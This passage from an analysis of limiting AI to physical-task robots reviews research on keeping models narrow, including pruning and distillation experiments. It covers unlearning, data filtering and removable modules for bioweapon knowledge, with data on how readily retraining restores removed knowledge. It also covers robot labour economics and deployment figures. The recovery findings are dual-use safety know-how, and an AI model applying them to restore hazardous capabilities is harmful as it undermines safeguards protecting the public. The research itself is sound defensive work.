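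General AI would still receive fewer resources of almost every kind than it does today, so spillovers don't make the restriction worse than having none. But because of them, even a long restriction might leave only a short delay once it ended. Much also depends on what happens to existing general models. A company that had kept a copy of GPT-6 Astra could start again from there, and the copy would probably be more useful to it than all the world's robot recordings.

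### Testing a model trained only on physical data

No published experiment seems to have measured the general cognitive ability of a large model trained only on physical data. Developers test for success at manual work, which is what they sell. The seven questions that Ma and colleagues set out for their study of human video all concern how to train better robot policies. *HumanScale* (2026) found that up to 5,000 hours of first-person video prepared robots better than the same amount of robot recordings, but it too measured only robot performance. Its models also started from a general video generator, so they hadn't learned from physical data alone. Generalist's GEN-1 comes closest to a model trained only on physical data, with all but 1% of its parameters trained from scratch.

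A model that has never learned a language can't take a written exam, but researchers could train it on a fixed amount of text and measure how fast it learns. They would compare it with two networks of the same design, one starting from random weights and one trained first on music or artificial grammars. If it learned to reason in text much faster than both, physical training would have given it a general ability. Researchers would need to tune the random weights carefully, since a poor choice seems to have produced much of the apparent benefit of training on the grids.

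Puzzles with real objects would test reasoning without words. A robot could watch someone move discs between pegs under an unexplained rule, then try to solve a much longer version. If it made successful plans many times longer than any in its training, supporters of restricting training to physical tasks should worry, because such planning is useful well beyond housework.

Researchers would have to run these tests on models of several sizes, with increasing amounts of data. Kareer and colleagues found that robots began to benefit from human recordings only after broad earlier training, and general reasoning might also appear suddenly. If a model trained on 500,000 hours did no better than one with random weights, a training rule would look fairly safe at that scale. That result might not hold at 100 million hours, so regulators would need to repeat the tests as the industry's datasets grew.

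## Whether a capable model can be kept narrow

Training on movements doesn't seem to make a model generally intelligent, but most of the best robot models start from a vision-language model (VLM) that already has some general ability. To satisfy a capability rule, developers would have to keep a model from acquiring that ability or remove it afterwards. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, examined both approaches and found a difficulty with each. They want narrow AI to succeed, for efficiency as well as safety.

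### Learning a hard skill from easier ones

Their main experiment uses parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. A small neural network receives a string of ones and zeros and has to answer 1 if certain positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 if they contain an even number. The network isn't told which positions count, so it has to learn them from examples with the right answers.

In Michaud and colleagues' version, each string begins with control bits that select a task. Suppose two control bits are followed by the six task bits 1 0 1 1 0 1. The first control bit selects positions 1, 3 and 4 of the task bits, and the second selects positions 2, 5 and 6.

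| Control bits | Positions that count | Ones in those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1, 3 and 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 2, 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | All six | 4 | 0 |

The last row is a composite task. A network could solve it by counting the ones in all six positions, but a network that has learned the two simple tasks can take a shortcut and combine their answers:

$$y_{\text{composite}} = y_1 \oplus y_2$$

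The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Here both simple answers are 1, so the composite answer is 0.

The real experiment had 64 task bits and four simple tasks with four positions each, so the composite task covered 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on composite examples alone, and none learned the task within two billion. Composite examples made up only a fifth of the mixed training data, so the successful networks saw fewer of them than the networks that failed on composite examples alone.

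This is because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still guesses the parity correctly only half the time, so its errors don't show that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network trained with the simple tasks can find each set of four separately, probably in its first layer, and combine the four answers in the next.

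Networks with only one hidden layer fit this explanation fairly well. Just 19 of 40 learned the composite task, and they took much longer. But they still did better than the networks that saw only composite examples, so combining answers across layers can't be the whole explanation.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that developers in many fields can train a specialised model on data from their field alone, and that self-driving cars don't need a broad corpus of text. Some driving companies have started using general models, but that doesn't show they need them.

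The successful networks in the experiment practised the parts of the composite task, not unrelated tasks. For a robot that folds shirts, the parts are skills like finding a corner, gripping cloth and pulling it flat, and a robots-only restriction would allow training on all of them. The result is a reason not to limit a model to recordings of one finished job. It supports training on web text only if one of the parts is something people mostly express in words, such as what they want done with leftovers.

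### Skills that share neurons

The other approach is to train a general model and remove the unwanted skills. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much the error on the wanted task changed without it,

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\right]\right|$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the error of the full network, $L(\theta_{-g})$ is the error after deleting neuron $g$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples of the wanted task. They then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first.

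Pruning would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether skills are separated this way, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite one. They then tried to keep one composite task and remove the other. Performance on the wanted task fell quickly as they pruned neurons, although a little retraining could restore it. But retraining often restored some of the unwanted skill too, even after they had pruned as much as they could while preserving the wanted one. The two skills evidently shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, so a developer couldn't assume that pruning which worked on one model would work on the next.

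Additional training before pruning solved the problem. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted task alone, with a penalty on its weights called the group lasso:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights $\theta_i$ of one neuron. The penalty pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted task needs them, so the wanted skill ends up in fewer neurons and the rest can be deleted. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the researchers could prune more heavily without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. Thorough removal of a skill is therefore possible, at least in a tiny network whose skills the researchers had defined.

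### Smaller models that may not be narrower

Michaud and colleagues also tried more realistic tasks, and compared pruning with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher". The first task was to recognise only even handwritten digits. For a given network size, pruning a general digit recogniser reached 97% accuracy with less training data than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning could also reach that accuracy with smaller networks, while the other methods couldn't reliably do so with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

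The second task was to predict Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about one billion parameters, and retrained it on Python files. The pruned model needed much less data to reach a given accuracy than models that started from random weights, including some that learned from an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The group lasso was less useful here, and pruning and retraining alone seemed more efficient.

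After retraining for a while, the model performed about as well with parts deleted at random as with parts chosen by score. Llama apparently has no distinct set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep while deleting the rest, or at least this scoring method doesn't find them.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants small specialised models, but they don't show that the models were narrow. The researchers tested the pruned Llama models only on Python, so the models may still have been able to answer many questions about history or chemistry. Pruning also has to start from a general model. A strict robots-only restriction would stop companies from training one, so they would have to use an existing model.

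Michaud and colleagues end by asking where a general model's intelligence comes from, which matters a lot for the restriction. If the model is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers can in principle copy the ones they want into a small model. If it applies a single algorithm to everything, a narrow model may never be as good as a general one. Their experiments don't settle this, and the truth could well be a mixture of the two.

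### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Most other work on removal concerns dangerous subjects. The usual method, unlearning, changes a finished model's weights so that the model does badly on a chosen subject. One common version, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to text on that subject in a random direction. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, unlearning can make models safer but sacrifices some good uses of the same knowledge. Unlearning also tends not to last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that limiting harmful knowledge in models that anyone can download and retrain has so far been "challenging to do robustly".

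Developers can instead filter the training data, so that the model never learns the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more careful version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

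In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual words and parts of words from training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. Context matters because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of about 30. The model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It became slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because real robot models are mostly larger than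 the ones tested.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on labelling the data correctly, and a few missed documents can teach a model a lot. Some researchers therefore let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part they can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of the weights in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

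This method still works when some text is mislabelled, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, even unlabelled biology text mostly changes the weights there. But with this method, the model learned general subjects about 5 or 6% less efficiently.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a single model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off had nearly the same effect as training without that subject. One training run produced a model that could provide five versions with different knowledge, which would take five runs if done by filtering the training data. The method worked at every size from 50 million to five billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues warn that if a wanted ability overlaps heavily with an unwanted one, no method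 may be able to separate them.

All of these methods require a developer to train the model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked with finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. They added new experts, trained the model to use them for text about biological threats, and then deleted them. Some of the knowledge remained, so they finished with a light round of unlearning. A Qwen model's score on a test of such knowledge fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of 57 subjects also fell, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Biology and health made up 15% of the questions on the broad test but accounted for more than half of the loss across the three models they tested.

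Most of these researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the model on the same subject. Jin and colleagues instead used ordinary training data with the life sciences left out.

| Work | Removed subject | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | The model still resisted after 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood |
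| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Full recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Full recovery took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | Four subjects | With about half a million tokens, the model resisted roughly as well as a filtered one |
| Jin and colleagues | Biological threats | The Qwen model's score rose to 42.8% after 250 million tokens, while the best unlearned version rose from 44.1% to 78.3% |

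In the test of Jin and colleagues' method, the removable experts stayed attached during the retraining and could absorb whatever the model relearned, and the researchers deleted them afterwards. A developer would prepare a model for release this way, but someone who bought a robot would be retraining a model without those experts, and might recover the knowledge more easily.

Overall, it is still much safer never to teach a model something, or to teach it only in a removable part, than to suppress it afterwards. This matters especially for robots because robot training is itself a form of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid a conventional safeguard but had no effect on their filtered models. A company that unlearned chemistry from a VLM and then fine-tuned it on robot recordings might bring some of the chemistry back by accident. None of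 these experiments used robot data, so the company would have to test for this.

### How much of its language model a robot needs

Under a robots-only restriction, a model should keep one large domain and lose most of the others, which is almost the opposite of removing one subject and keeping everything else. This makes filtering easier in one way, because it doesn't matter if law and poetry are also removed, but the developer has to know what the robot needs.

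Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Drop-Then-Recovery* that robots can do without much of the language part of a VLM. They deleted whole layers from vision-language-action models (VLAs) and then retrained the models on robot tasks. π0.5's average success rate on a set of simulated tabletop tasks rose from 91.7% to 93.3% after it lost half of its 18 language layers, and was 91.0% with only two left. The model depended much more on its vision layers, and deleting half of those instead cut success to about 81%.

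Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, went further by making every language layer narrower. They shrank π0.5's language part from 2.34 billion parameters to 90 million, then let the robot practise in simulation. It succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the full model with the same practice. On the longest tasks, the gap was about eight percentage points. A language model with 90 million parameters can hold very little knowledge of chemistry or programming, so heavy pruning probably removes a lot of general ability even when it doesn't target particular subjects, but neither group tested this.

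These tests also use short instructions, like "pick up the red cup", and Sun and Feng's team warn that such benchmarks may hardly test whether a robot understands what it is told. When the team made conditions less familiar, the deleted layers proved useful, and not only for language. When the simulated arm started in an unusual position, the full π0.5 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the version with half its language layers and 36% for the version with only two.

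The researchers found something similar with a real robot arm that sorted parcels. In familiar conditions, the full model succeeded 75% of the time and the version with two language layers 67%. When they removed the container that held the parcels, the success rates fell to 60% and 40%. The second comparison rests on only 20 attempts with each model, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the simulations. A robot running a heavily pruned model might work well in a warehouse but struggle in a home.

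### What a household robot could forget

Programming is the easiest subject to leave out of a VLA's training data. A VLA outputs movements, and it doesn't need to write software to work in a kitchen. Code would also be simple to remove, since most of it is in separate files that are easy to recognise. Advanced mathematics, network security and the methods of AI research could probably be left out too.

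Chemistry and biology are harder to remove safely. A robot doesn't need synthesis routes or virology, but it does need to know that bleach and acid are dangerous together and that cooked chicken shouldn't go back on the plate that held it raw. The experiments suggest that knowledge close to the removed subject suffers most, so a crude filter could make a robot less safe. Filtering individual words and adding safety lessons written for robots would both help.

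A household robot almost certainly needs broad knowledge of objects, instructions and people's wishes to tidy a kitchen. Unwanted knowledge may be mixed in with this. Ranjan (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, argues that unwanted knowledge in a vision-language-action (VLA) model can be spread across the vision part, the language part and the connection between them, so unlearning it in only one of these is often not enough.

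Knowledge of people is harder to limit than knowledge of chemistry. A robot that can tell when someone is tired or embarrassed will probably be more pleasant to live with, but the same understanding is useful for persuasion and deception. Planning is also hard to limit. A robot needs it to see that the dishwasher has to be emptied first, and supporters of the restriction worry about a more advanced form of the same ability. Knowledge of people and planning don't have their own vocabularies, so a filter can't easily find the text a model learns them from. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Planning seems closer to a general tendency, although nobody appears to have tried filtering it out.

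A robot can also look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question about biological threats, and the models did well. A robot with a narrow model and a web search tool, like the one Google gives its robot planner, would therefore be less narrow than the model alone.

The owner might also retrain the robot's model. For biological weapons, getting good training data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of help from experts. Data is not an obstacle for programming, because there is plenty of free code to train on. But retraining can't give a small model the abilities of a large one, so a robot with a three-billion-parameter model would still program poorly after being retrained on code.

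This is another reason to build robots on small VLMs in addition to filtering the training data. Limiting a model's size also limits abilities like planning that filters can't isolate, though it would make household robots worse at handling unexpected events.

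## What robots alone could add to the economy

In the United States, mainly physical tasks take up roughly 30% of paid working time and account for about 20% of wages, although the exact figures depend on what counts as physical. If manual work made up most of the economy instead, a rule that made robots somewhat worse at housework could still be worthwhile.

### How much work is physical

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels*, 30.3% of American workers had sedentary jobs in 2025, and 33.7% had jobs that required only light strength. The other 36% had jobs that required at least medium strength. This includes 29.1% whose jobs required medium strength, for example to lift 26 to 50 pounds for up to a third of the day, and 6.9% whose jobs required more.

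These strength categories are a poor guide to what robots could take over. A veterinary assistant's job can count as medium-strength work because the assistant spends 2% of the day lifting 30-pound bags of dog food. The light category includes almost all middle school teachers, but also 83% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, whose work is the classic job for a robot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers spend 55.1% of the day standing and that only 14.7% can telework. These figures mostly show that jobs require people to be present, including jobs such as teaching, where someone may stand all day but isn't paid for physical work.

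In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) come closer to an answer by dividing jobs into tasks. They used a government survey of which tasks workers perform and how often. They converted these frequencies into yearly totals, counting a daily task 260 times, and assumed that all tasks within an occupation take the same amount of time each time they are done. They then used a language model to sort the tasks into six categories, three of which are manual.

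| Kind of manual task | Examples | Share of working time | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Sorting, repetitive assembly | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Non-routine | Truck driving, cleaning, complex repairs | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Personal service | Caregiving, hairdressing | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| All manual | | 28.9% | 20.0% |

The estimates cover the equivalent of about 84 million full-time workers. They are approximate because the survey doesn't record how long each task takes. Each task also has to fit into a single category, so lifting a patient while watching for signs of pain counts as either manual or cognitive. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports a similar result from the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that about two-thirds of US working hours go to non-physical work.

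None of these figures includes unpaid housework. A robot that did laundry at home would free a lot of time without adding much to measured output. Physical work also makes up a larger share of the total in countries where more people farm or work in factories. So 20% is a reasonable estimate of the share of American wages at stake, but it understates what robots would be worth to households and to much of the world.

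### What factory robots have changed so far

Factories have used robots long enough for economists to measure the effects. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. An industry that buys robots may be growing for other reasons, so they predicted each industry's robot use from how much of its work before robots spread consisted of tasks that robots could later do. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which raised productivity by roughly 5% over the period. Robots also lowered prices. Total employment didn't fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did.

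*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found more harm to workers. It compared areas of the United States that depended heavily on industries adopting robots with areas that depended on them less, between 1990 and 2007. To exclude causes specific to America, it measured how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers reduced wages by 0.42% and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, after allowing for the benefits other areas gained from cheaper goods.

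Germany had far more robots per worker, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that they had no effect on total employment in German local areas between 1994 and 2014, because new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. Factory jobs fell because factories hired fewer young people, while existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employers, often in a new role. Productivity rose, but workers received a smaller share of the income.

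Studies of individual companies show even better results. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25% within four years and took on more staff. But companies without robots lost jobs, probably in part to those competitors, so the adopters' gains are a poor guide to the effect on the economy as a whole.

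Together these studies suggest that factory robots have been useful but not transformative. The studies are only weak evidence about much better robots, because nearly all the machines they covered were fixed arms that repeated a few programmed movements. But the German and American results show that the same technology can affect workers quite differently depending on how employers respond to it.

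### Why cheap manual work runs into a bottleneck

A housebuilder with unlimited free robot labour could lay bricks as fast as it liked, but it would still need architects, surveyors, buyers and managers, and the robots would soon have to wait for them. Economists call this a Baumol effect. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that essential tasks that are hard to automate can hold back growth even when nearly everything else has become productive.

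A small, purely illustrative model gives a sense of how much this matters:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.4/P + 0.6/C}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $P$ is the output of physical work and $C$ is the output of cognitive work. $P$ and $C$ both start at 1, so $Y$ does too. The numbers 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of income that the two kinds of work earn at the start.

If robots multiply physical output by ten, total output rises only to 1.56 times its original level. Even unlimited physical output would raise it no further than 1.67 times, because the term $0.6/C$ does not change. Multiplying cognitive output by ten instead raises total output to 2.17 times its original level. Multiplying both by ten raises it to 10 times, which is much more than the two separate gains combined.

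A starting share of 40% for physical work is also generous, since manual tasks account for about 20% of American wages. Including payments for machines and buildings might justify a share somewhat above 20%. The next table shows total output for several starting shares.

| Physical share at the start | Physical output × 10 | Unlimited physical output | Cognitive output × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 3.57 |
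| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 2.70 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.82 |

The results depend even more on how easily people can substitute one kind of work for the other. If cleaning became nearly free, for example, households might buy much more of it and less legal advice. A more general version of the model is

$$Y = \left(0.4\,P^{\rho} + 0.6\,C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

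where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, is higher when substitution is easier. The original example has $\rho = -1$ and so $\sigma = 0.5$. When $\sigma = 1$, the formula becomes $Y = P^{0.4}C^{0.6}$, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Physical output × 10 | Unlimited physical output | Cognitive output × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
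| 1 | 2.51 | Unlimited | 3.98 |
| 2 | 3.48 | Unlimited | 5.28 |

Multiplying both kinds of output by ten still gives 10 in every row. If the elasticity were 1 or more, robots alone could raise output without limit, which would greatly strengthen the case for a robots-only restriction. An elasticity that high seems unlikely for the economy as a whole. No number of bricklayers can replace the design of a bridge, although people would find new uses for cheap physical work.

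The fraction of AI's benefits that the restriction would preserve also depends on how capable AI becomes. Suppose the share is 40% and $\sigma = 0.5$. If unrestricted AI would raise both kinds of output by 1%, robots alone would deliver about 40% of the gain. If it would double both, they would deliver 25%, and if it would multiply both by ten, only 6%. So the restriction would give up fairly little output if general AI turned out to be a modest improvement on people, and a great deal if it turned out to be as powerful as the people who fear it expect.

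The model doesn't account for people changing jobs. If robots took over all manual tasks in Bouquet and Sheffi's data and everyone who had done them moved into cognitive work, the amount of cognitive labour would rise by about 40%. If the newcomers were as productive as existing workers, the ceiling would rise from 1.67 to about 2.3. Retraining would take years and wouldn't work for everyone, so the real ceiling would probably be between the two.

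### How published growth models treat the two kinds of work

Several recent growth models make assumptions like those in the small example. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) divides production into physical capital, which includes robots and computers, and cognitive work by people or AI. Every machine needs a person or an AI to operate it. In the model's main numerical version, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is below 1, so each extra machine adds less output than the last unless cognitive work grows too. The model doesn't exactly match a robots-only restriction, because it counts the AI that steers a robot as cognitive work.

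*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a similar division and leaves human manual labour out of its future scenarios. It finds that as long as automation is partial, human cognitive work limits output. Long-run growth then depends on technology that makes people better at the tasks machines can't do. A robots-only restriction would leave tasks like research and design to people and ban the technology most likely to help with them.

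*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, also allows unautomated tasks to hold back automated ones. It sets the strength of this effect with a single fixed number, and acknowledges that the real pattern is likely to be much richer. The small example has the same weakness. Nobody can measure how easily physical and cognitive work would replace each other in an economy with ten times as much of one, because no such economy has existed.

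Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, examines a world where AI does the cognitive work and people keep some manual tasks, the opposite of a robots-only world. Using the Cobb–Douglas form, Bara shows that workers would keep a constant share of income, equal to the share that physical work earns. In the numerical example, labour's share falls from 100% to 50% after 11.5 years, when AI takes over cognitive work, and to zero after about 92 years, when it takes over physical work too.

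The long delay comes from an assumption that physical tasks need ten million times as much computation as cognitive ones. That looks far too high, since π0.7 folds laundry with about five billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. Robots lag mainly because of scarce data and weak hardware. But the result about income doesn't depend on the dates, and it also applies if robots do the physical work and people keep the cognitive work. People would then keep the share of income that cognitive work earns.

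### What society would give up

Bouquet and Sheffi's data also allow a rough comparison between the work robots could do and the work general AI could speed up. They used existing ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A chatbot alone could do this for tasks that account for 15% of wages, and software built around a language model could do it for tasks that account for another 51%. Halving the time for all of these tasks would save about a third of the wage bill, compared with a fifth if robots did every manual task for free.

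The comparison favors robots because it assumes they can do all manual work, from fitting pipes to cutting hair. The ratings for language models describe what was technically possible with GPT-4, so they understate what current models could do. They also measure potential rather than what companies have achieved, so neither saving is a forecast. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* gives a higher estimate, that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours. According to Robotics & Automation News, software would do most of this.

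The first loss would be AI tools that people already use. Programmers would have to write and check code without AI assistants, so companies would need more people to make the same software. Robot makers would also lose this help, which saved a lot of time in Project Fetch.

Under a strict rule, hospitals could buy robots to carry samples, clean floors and perhaps assist in surgery, but not AI that reads scans or suggests a diagnosis. An exception for narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold would preserve a lot of value, but it would bring the proposal closer to Aguirre's tool AI.

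The biggest loss from limiting AI to robots is probably in science. A discovery can help everyone and lead to more discoveries, while a tool that helps one accountant saves that accountant's time. The simple model doesn't capture this because it assumes people use up cognitive output in the year it is produced. It also leaves out the value of the lives that earlier cures would save.

Supporters of the restriction can answer that the comparison should include the chance of a catastrophe, and that may settle the question for anyone who thinks the danger is large. But the case for the restriction then has to depend on safety, because robots alone would provide only a small part of the economic benefit that powerful general AI could bring.

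### Where robots stand in late 2026

Old-fashioned robots do most of the useful robotic work today. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China and only about 38,500 in the United States. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries as the main users in China.

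That is still very few robots compared with people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* give a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and 1,066 in South Korea, the most of any country. The federation, which represents the industry, forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, about a third more than in 2025. Such steady growth is far from a tenfold increase in physical output, and even further from an industry in which robots build more robots.

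Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%. According to the federation's breakdown in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), transport and logistics accounted for 47% of sales, followed by robots that guide visitors or provide information, and then by cleaning robots, which mostly clean floors. The best-selling robots move things around or drive over a surface, and few of them need good hands.

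Humanoids attract much more attention, but their numbers are small and uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts of shipments, 19,100 and over 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports nearly 25,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports over 16,000 for the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the first nine months, and attributes most of the growth to shops, theme parks and public venues.

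Few of these machines replace a worker. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were doing no productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to collect data for training AI. Carmakers were testing them in single- or double-digit numbers. The federation adds that humanoids often need a remote human operator and that the business case for them in factories is still weak.

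Forecasts are much higher. Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If the DIGITIMES figures are right, manufacturers would have to ship more humanoids in the last three months of 2026 than in the first nine to reach 90,000.

Some paid deployments outside the humanoid market are larger, and Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the most impressive. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Amazon runs a robot model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots, and that the farm-equipment maker AGCO will use humanoids in a Kansas factory in 2027.

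Weak hands still limit what robots can do. Inference Magazine cites an advanced five-fingered hand that can hold only four kilograms, while a strong worker can lift 50 or more with each hand. Industrial arms are much stronger, but they are heavy and usually stay in one place. A robot with the five-fingered hands could fold towels but would be little use for moving furniture.

Public figures for the cost of an hour of robot work are scarce, and most come from companies with something to sell. A rough calculation shows why reliability matters more than the price of the machine:

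$$c = \frac{m + w/n}{s}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of having robots do an hour of a person's work, $m$ is the hourly cost of a robot, $w$ is the operator's hourly wage, $n$ is the number of robots each operator looks after, and $s$ is the robot's speed compared with a person's. Suppose a $30,000 robot lasts for 12,000 hours of work and needs another $30,000 of upkeep over that time, so $m$ is $5. The operator earns $30 an hour, the same as the worker the robot replaces. The robot attempts 300 picks an hour, half as many as a person, and each failure takes the operator two minutes to fix.

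| Successful picks | Failures per hour | Robots per operator | Cost of a person's hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 1 | $70 |
| 99% | 3 | 10 | $16 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 100 | $10.60 |

At 90%, the robot costs more than twice as much as the worker, and it would still cost $60 if the machine itself were free. At 99%, it costs about half as much. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why robots have spread in warehouses, where they often exceed 99%, but hardly at all in homes. They also explain why a robot that always needs a remote operator doesn't yet save money, unless the operator lives somewhere with much lower wages.

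### Who would gain and who would lose

Consumers would gain from cheaper goods, and robot owners would gain if competition didn't force prices down too quickly. Manual workers stand to lose the most. In the illustrative model with tenfold physical output, total income from physical work falls from 0.40 to about 0.10, while income from cognitive work rises from 0.60 to 1.46. Robots and people would split that smaller physical-work income across ten times as much work, so pay per unit of physical work would fall by about 98%. Even with an elasticity of 1, it would fall by three-quarters.

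Real wages would probably fall, but not that far, because people would leave such jobs and robots can't do all manual work. A robots-only restriction would protect office workers from competition with AI, but not manual workers. Bara's model describes the reverse, where machines can't take over the work of plumbers and carers.

Limiting AI to physical-task robots would mostly favour people who are already better off. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) measured how often people used Claude for the tasks in each occupation, and found that exposure was higher in well-paid jobs that require more education, although the correlation with income was small. A rule that shielded those jobs and automated the others could easily increase inequality, unless governments taxed some of the gains and spent them on the workers who lost out.

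Robots are less certain to cause unemployment than to lower pay. HumanoidMegaHub describes a logistics centre that Aeon, Japan's largest retailer, opened in October 2026. The centre has more than 90 robots that work three to four times as fast as people, and it needed 39 fewer workers. Aeon's total workforce grew by over 11,000 in the same year. That growth may have had nothing to do with robots, but it shows that a company can automate a building and keep hiring elsewhere. The German evidence suggests that young people looking for a first job may be hurt more than those who already have one.

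Ageing societies have the most to gain, since they will have fewer people to do manual work and more who need care. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Service robots see global growth boom*, staff shortages are a key reason companies buy service robots. But ageing alone doesn't guarantee investment. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations, yet its factories installed 19% fewer robots in 2025 than the year before.

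Robots don't always replace people in care work, either. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) studied Japanese nursing homes, using regional differences in subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes with robots employed more carers on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots mostly helped with lifting and monitoring, which made the job easier but still left work for carers. More capable robots might replace more staff, but in a country short of carers, that would be a much smaller problem than leaving the work undone.

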